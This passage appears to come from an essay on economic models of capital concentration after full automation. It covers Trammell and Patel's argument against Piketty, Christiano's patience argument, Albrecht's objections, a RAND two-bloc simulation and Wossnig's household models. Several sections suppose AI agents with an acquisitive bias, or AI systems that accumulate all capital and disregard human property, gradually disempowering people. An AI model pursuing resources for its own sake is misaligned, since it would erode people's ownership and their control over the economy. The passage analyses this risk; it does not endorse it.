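An agent that keeps one extra cent of every dollar it earns is the better example of a slight acquisitive bias. Even at a 50% return, a group of such agents would need 920 years to concentrate resources. Everyone else's capital would have to double about 530 times in that period, and growth would stop long before then.

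The table assumes that owners reinvest continuously. If income arrives once a year, the 46 years become 67, because the faster-growing group loses more from the delay. At a 5% return, the same delay lengthens 460 years to only 480. A short cycle therefore makes a larger proportional difference when returns are high, but the rate of return matters much more than the length of the cycle.

A large difference in saving could concentrate capital quickly in Binder's economy. If a group reinvested everything and doubled its capital every year, while everyone else reinvested half and took 20 months to double theirs, the group's share of capital would grow from 1% to half in about 17 years. Everyone else's capital would double only ten times in that period, so the group might reach half before energy ran out.

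### Why labour has held capital back

These calculations assume that the return stays fixed as capital accumulates. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained why that has been a bad assumption in the past and why AI might make it a good one. They were responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

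Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because machines have needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. When the rich accumulate capital faster than the workforce grows, the return on each machine falls and wages rise, which limits further accumulation.

Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own all the wells in a desert. One owner who digs a new well gets richer, but if all of them dig, the price of water collapses. If they sell ten times as much water at a twentieth of the price, for example, their total income halves. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that capital has behaved like this. The review found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States.

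Full automation would remove the check. An economy is fully automated in this sense when capital is abundant and every good or service has a machine-made version or a close substitute, even if some people still work. An extra robot then no longer needs an extra worker, so returns can stay high as robots multiply, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, inequality would settle at a very high level. Any lasting difference in saving rates would make it keep growing. Trammell and Patel expect investing skill to matter less, since everyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice. Nearly everything would eventually belong to owners who started rich, saved the most and took the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth.

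They don't say how long this would take. The gap in saving rates multiplied by the return determines the pace, as in the table above. High returns can also mean that an owner who spends only a small share of their assets saves most of their income. American law generally requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. A foundation that spends exactly 5% doesn't grow at a 5% return, but at a 50% return it reinvests 90% of its income.

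What people own at the start could matter even more than how much they save. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would gain little value from automation. Suppose automated capital makes up 1% of all wealth and doubles every year, while everything else keeps its value and nobody moves money between the two. The owners of the automated capital would hold half of all wealth in under seven years, without being any thriftier or more acquisitive than anyone else.

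Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He began with a simple model in which whoever controls resources also controls what those resources produce. Each owner's share of resources stays constant if all owners reinvest everything. If some spend more than others, the most patient owners end up with nearly everything, and shares then stop changing.

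Christiano argued that history hasn't followed this model because people are the most important resource and nobody can control the next generation of them. The owners of machines, however, can also own whatever the machines make. If cheap machine intelligence made human labour almost worthless, the distribution of resources at that moment might last for a very long time. He found this plausible but far from certain.

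In Christiano's argument, the pace also depends on how much actors differ in patience. The argument is about which values control resources, so it applies to a patient AI system as well as a patient family. Christiano worried that much of the influence might pass to machines with alien values, but his argument doesn't show that any AI system would be more patient than its rivals.

### Objections and answers

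Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts it would reach 100%. For that to happen while labour still has some value, capital would have to accumulate without limit. The return on each additional machine would then always have to exceed depreciation plus the reward savers demand for waiting.

Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine must return 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps when capital earns 70% or 80% of all income.

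Binder's economy would meet this threshold for a while. It doubles about once a year even after replacing worn-out equipment, and fast-ageing chips are only a small part of its capital. It couldn't keep meeting the threshold forever, because land and energy are finite.

But a group can come to own half of all capital without unlimited growth. Suppose accumulation stops when capital returns 3% a year after depreciation. If the group reinvests that 3% and everyone else spends it, the group's capital grows about three percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and its share rises from 1% to half in roughly 155 years. Albrecht's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that workers would earn almost nothing than against the claim that patient owners would pull ahead. Wages would still slow those owners down, as they did in Vilks's simulations.

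As a remedy, Trammell and Patel want a global progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that the tax would lead people to save less, which would leave workers with fewer machines and lower wages.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz answers that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour in a world where capital has already replaced it completely. He thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion obviously follows from their premises, but he objects to their unstated premises that people will still own the capital and make sensible decisions about it, and that AI systems far more capable than these owners will respect their property.

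If AI systems are allowed to own capital, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it, because the best returns would go to the systems that seek them. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expects the human share to fall to about zero, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AI systems would know better than people which to buy.

Trammell gave a partial answer in a June 2026 podcast with Patel and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind. He said that, excluding tiny companies, private companies account for well under 20% of the market value of American companies, so ordinary investors can still invest in most of the economy. That makes it easier to know what to buy, but it doesn't protect anyone's property rights.

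In the same conversation, Patel suggested that competition would favour firms or AI agents that never stop trying to grow. Trammell agreed that an owner who always wants more capital would save more and eventually hold most of the wealth. He said such people have always existed, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

Imas replied that rich people usually accumulate to be admired, and end up spending much of what they have. But he accepted that the argument would work for an agent that wanted accumulation for its own sake. This is the closest any of these economists come to discussing an acquisitive bias in AI, and none of them estimates how large it would be.

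An AI system might raise the saving rate without owning anything. If it managed a company or a trust and decided how much to reinvest, a preference for growth would have the same effect as an owner's patience. People would still own the gains, at least legally.

Trammell also explained why a robot boom might pay savers less than it seems to. Suppose one robot can become a hundred within a year, but the price of robots falls almost as fast. Someone who saves a robot can then buy little more of anything else at the end of the year. The falling price doesn't change how many robots one owner has relative to another, but it weakens the reason to save and makes robots a smaller part of total wealth, which also includes land.

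### When a lead feeds itself

A constant difference in saving changes the log-odds at a constant rate. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, studies an edge that can grow as the leader pulls ahead. It considers two competing blocs of countries, one of which starts with an advantage in AI that lasts between 3 and 24 months. It assumes that AI can do all human work and that both blocs save the same fraction of their income.

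The model tracks the leader's advantage in AI technology, in the use of AI across the economy, and in the hardware that runs it. These gaps tend to close as the follower catches up. But better technology encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the technology. When hardware is plentiful, this loop makes the lead grow if

**β × ρ > dₓ × d_z**

Here β is the effect of use on technology, ρ is the effect of technology on use, and dₓ and d_z are the rates at which the technology and use gaps would close on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9, and dₓ and d_z are both 0.2 a year. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead keeps growing. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware, or use better AI to speed up AI research directly.

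Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half of them, and the blocs converged in about a fifth. In logarithms, a 100-fold gap is almost exactly as far as going from a 1% share to a half share. Covering that distance in 20 years takes an average edge of 0.23 a year.

Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the simulations that reached the 100-fold gap. These simulations took about 10 years on average to reach it, which implies an average edge of 0.46 a year, the same as that of the founder who made $100 billion in 25 years. When the follower responded after the gap had reached fivefold, strong restrictions on the leader's computing power and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap in 12% of the cases with self-improving AI and 93% of those without it.

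These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters, so they aren't forecasts. Sytsma drew the self-improvement parameter uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about 62% of simulations had self-improving AI by design. The model tests whether a country's head start can become permanent, and it leaves out misaligned AI. An AI agent with an acquisitive bias would need some similar feedback to benefit in the same way.

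### Households with different returns

Concentration can also stop well short of one owner. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models 2,000 households that earn different returns on their wealth. Each household's return tends to stay above or below average for some time, but the gap shrinks by 8% a year, so it halves about every eight years. The table shows where inequality settles.

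| Standard deviation of returns between households | Share of wealth held by the richest 1% | Share held by the richest 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12% | 35% | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 24% | 53% | 0.63 |
| 7 points | 39% | 68% | 0.75 |

The first column measures how widely returns vary across all households, not one group's lead over another. The model runs for 600 annual periods, long enough for a permanent lead of even one point a year to take a group from 1% of total wealth to more than half. Wossnig's households don't have permanent leads, but one whose return starts 5 points above average can expect its advantage to add up to about 0.63 in logarithms, which multiplies its relative wealth by 1.9.

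Household turnover and wages also hold concentration back. Each year poorer newcomers replace 2% of households, and workers use some of their wages to buy shares. Full automation, as Trammell and Patel use the term, would remove most of the wages, and trusts or much longer lives could remove most of the turnover.

Wossnig also simulates a country that gets its AI from a foreign company. The company charges an annual licence fee of about 13% of the country's output and uses the money to buy shares in the country's businesses. It ends up with about 70% of the country's capital. A 10% levy on AI revenue reduces that to 51%, and redistributing 30% of the licence fee to residents reduces it to 40%.

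The foreign company has a lasting source of income that nobody competes away, and the size of the fee determines how quickly it accumulates capital. The AI earns the money, but its owners decide to reinvest it, so the result depends on their market power and would be the same if the AI had no acquisitive bias. The 70% figure is an extreme case for a fee of this size, because the company can't spend its income on the country's goods and has to buy assets instead. If the fee rose as AI took over more of the work, the company would end up with almost all of the country's capital.
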